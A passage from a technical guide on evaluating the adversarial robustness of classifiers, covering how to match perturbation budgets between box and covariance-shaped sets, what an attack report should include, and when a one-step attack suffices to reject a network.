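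Giving the covariance-shaped set the same volume as the box makes little sense with many features. For 784 uncorrelated features with equal variances, it would let a single feature change 13.6 times as far as the box does. Matching the sets by Euclidean length resembles the rule Erdemir and colleagues used to compare training methods. Here it enlarges the covariance-shaped set until the set contains almost exactly the worst change in the box, and the gap disappears.

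Known harmless changes, when such data exist, give the fairest way to match the budgets. Examples are differences between two measurements of the same object, or between two honest applications by the same customer a week apart. The tester sets each budget so that its set contains, say, 95% of these differences. The 1.16 in the table assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution with the same correlation as the data. Without such data, it is better to report accuracy over a range of budgets for each set than to rely on one pair. In either case, the tester should choose the rule before seeing the results.

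### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the attack from the report, ideally with the code and the trained network. The report should state:

- The units of every feature and how the tester rescaled them.
- The allowed set, including frozen features, exact rules and the data used to estimate any covariance matrix.
- The budget, with accuracy at several values and on unaltered inputs.
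- The number of steps and restarts, the step size, the loss and the software version.
- The number of inputs, and the share that withstood every attack.
- How far the attacked data depart from the clean data, measured by changes in histograms and correlations and by the share of records that break known rules.

The share of inputs that withstand every attack can be much lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 of 100 inputs, and 20 inputs are fooled by both. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but only 40% of inputs withstand both. The number of inputs also matters, because a figure of 48% from 100 inputs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

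Whether a robustness figure is good enough depends on what the network is used for. Mahmood and colleagues consider a close election in which a dishonest printer puts altered bubbles on every ballot. The attack reverses a two-point lead even though the network still classifies 90% of the altered blank bubbles correctly.

### When one step is enough

Failing a one-step test is enough reason to reject a network. If the changes stay in the allowed set and don't alter the true class, every error is a real failure, however crude the search. For example, a single step showed that Mądry's ordinarily trained MNIST network was not robust. The test is therefore useful for screening many candidates, provided that those that pass then get a full evaluation.

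For a linear two-class model, one sign step also gives the exact robust accuracy in the box.
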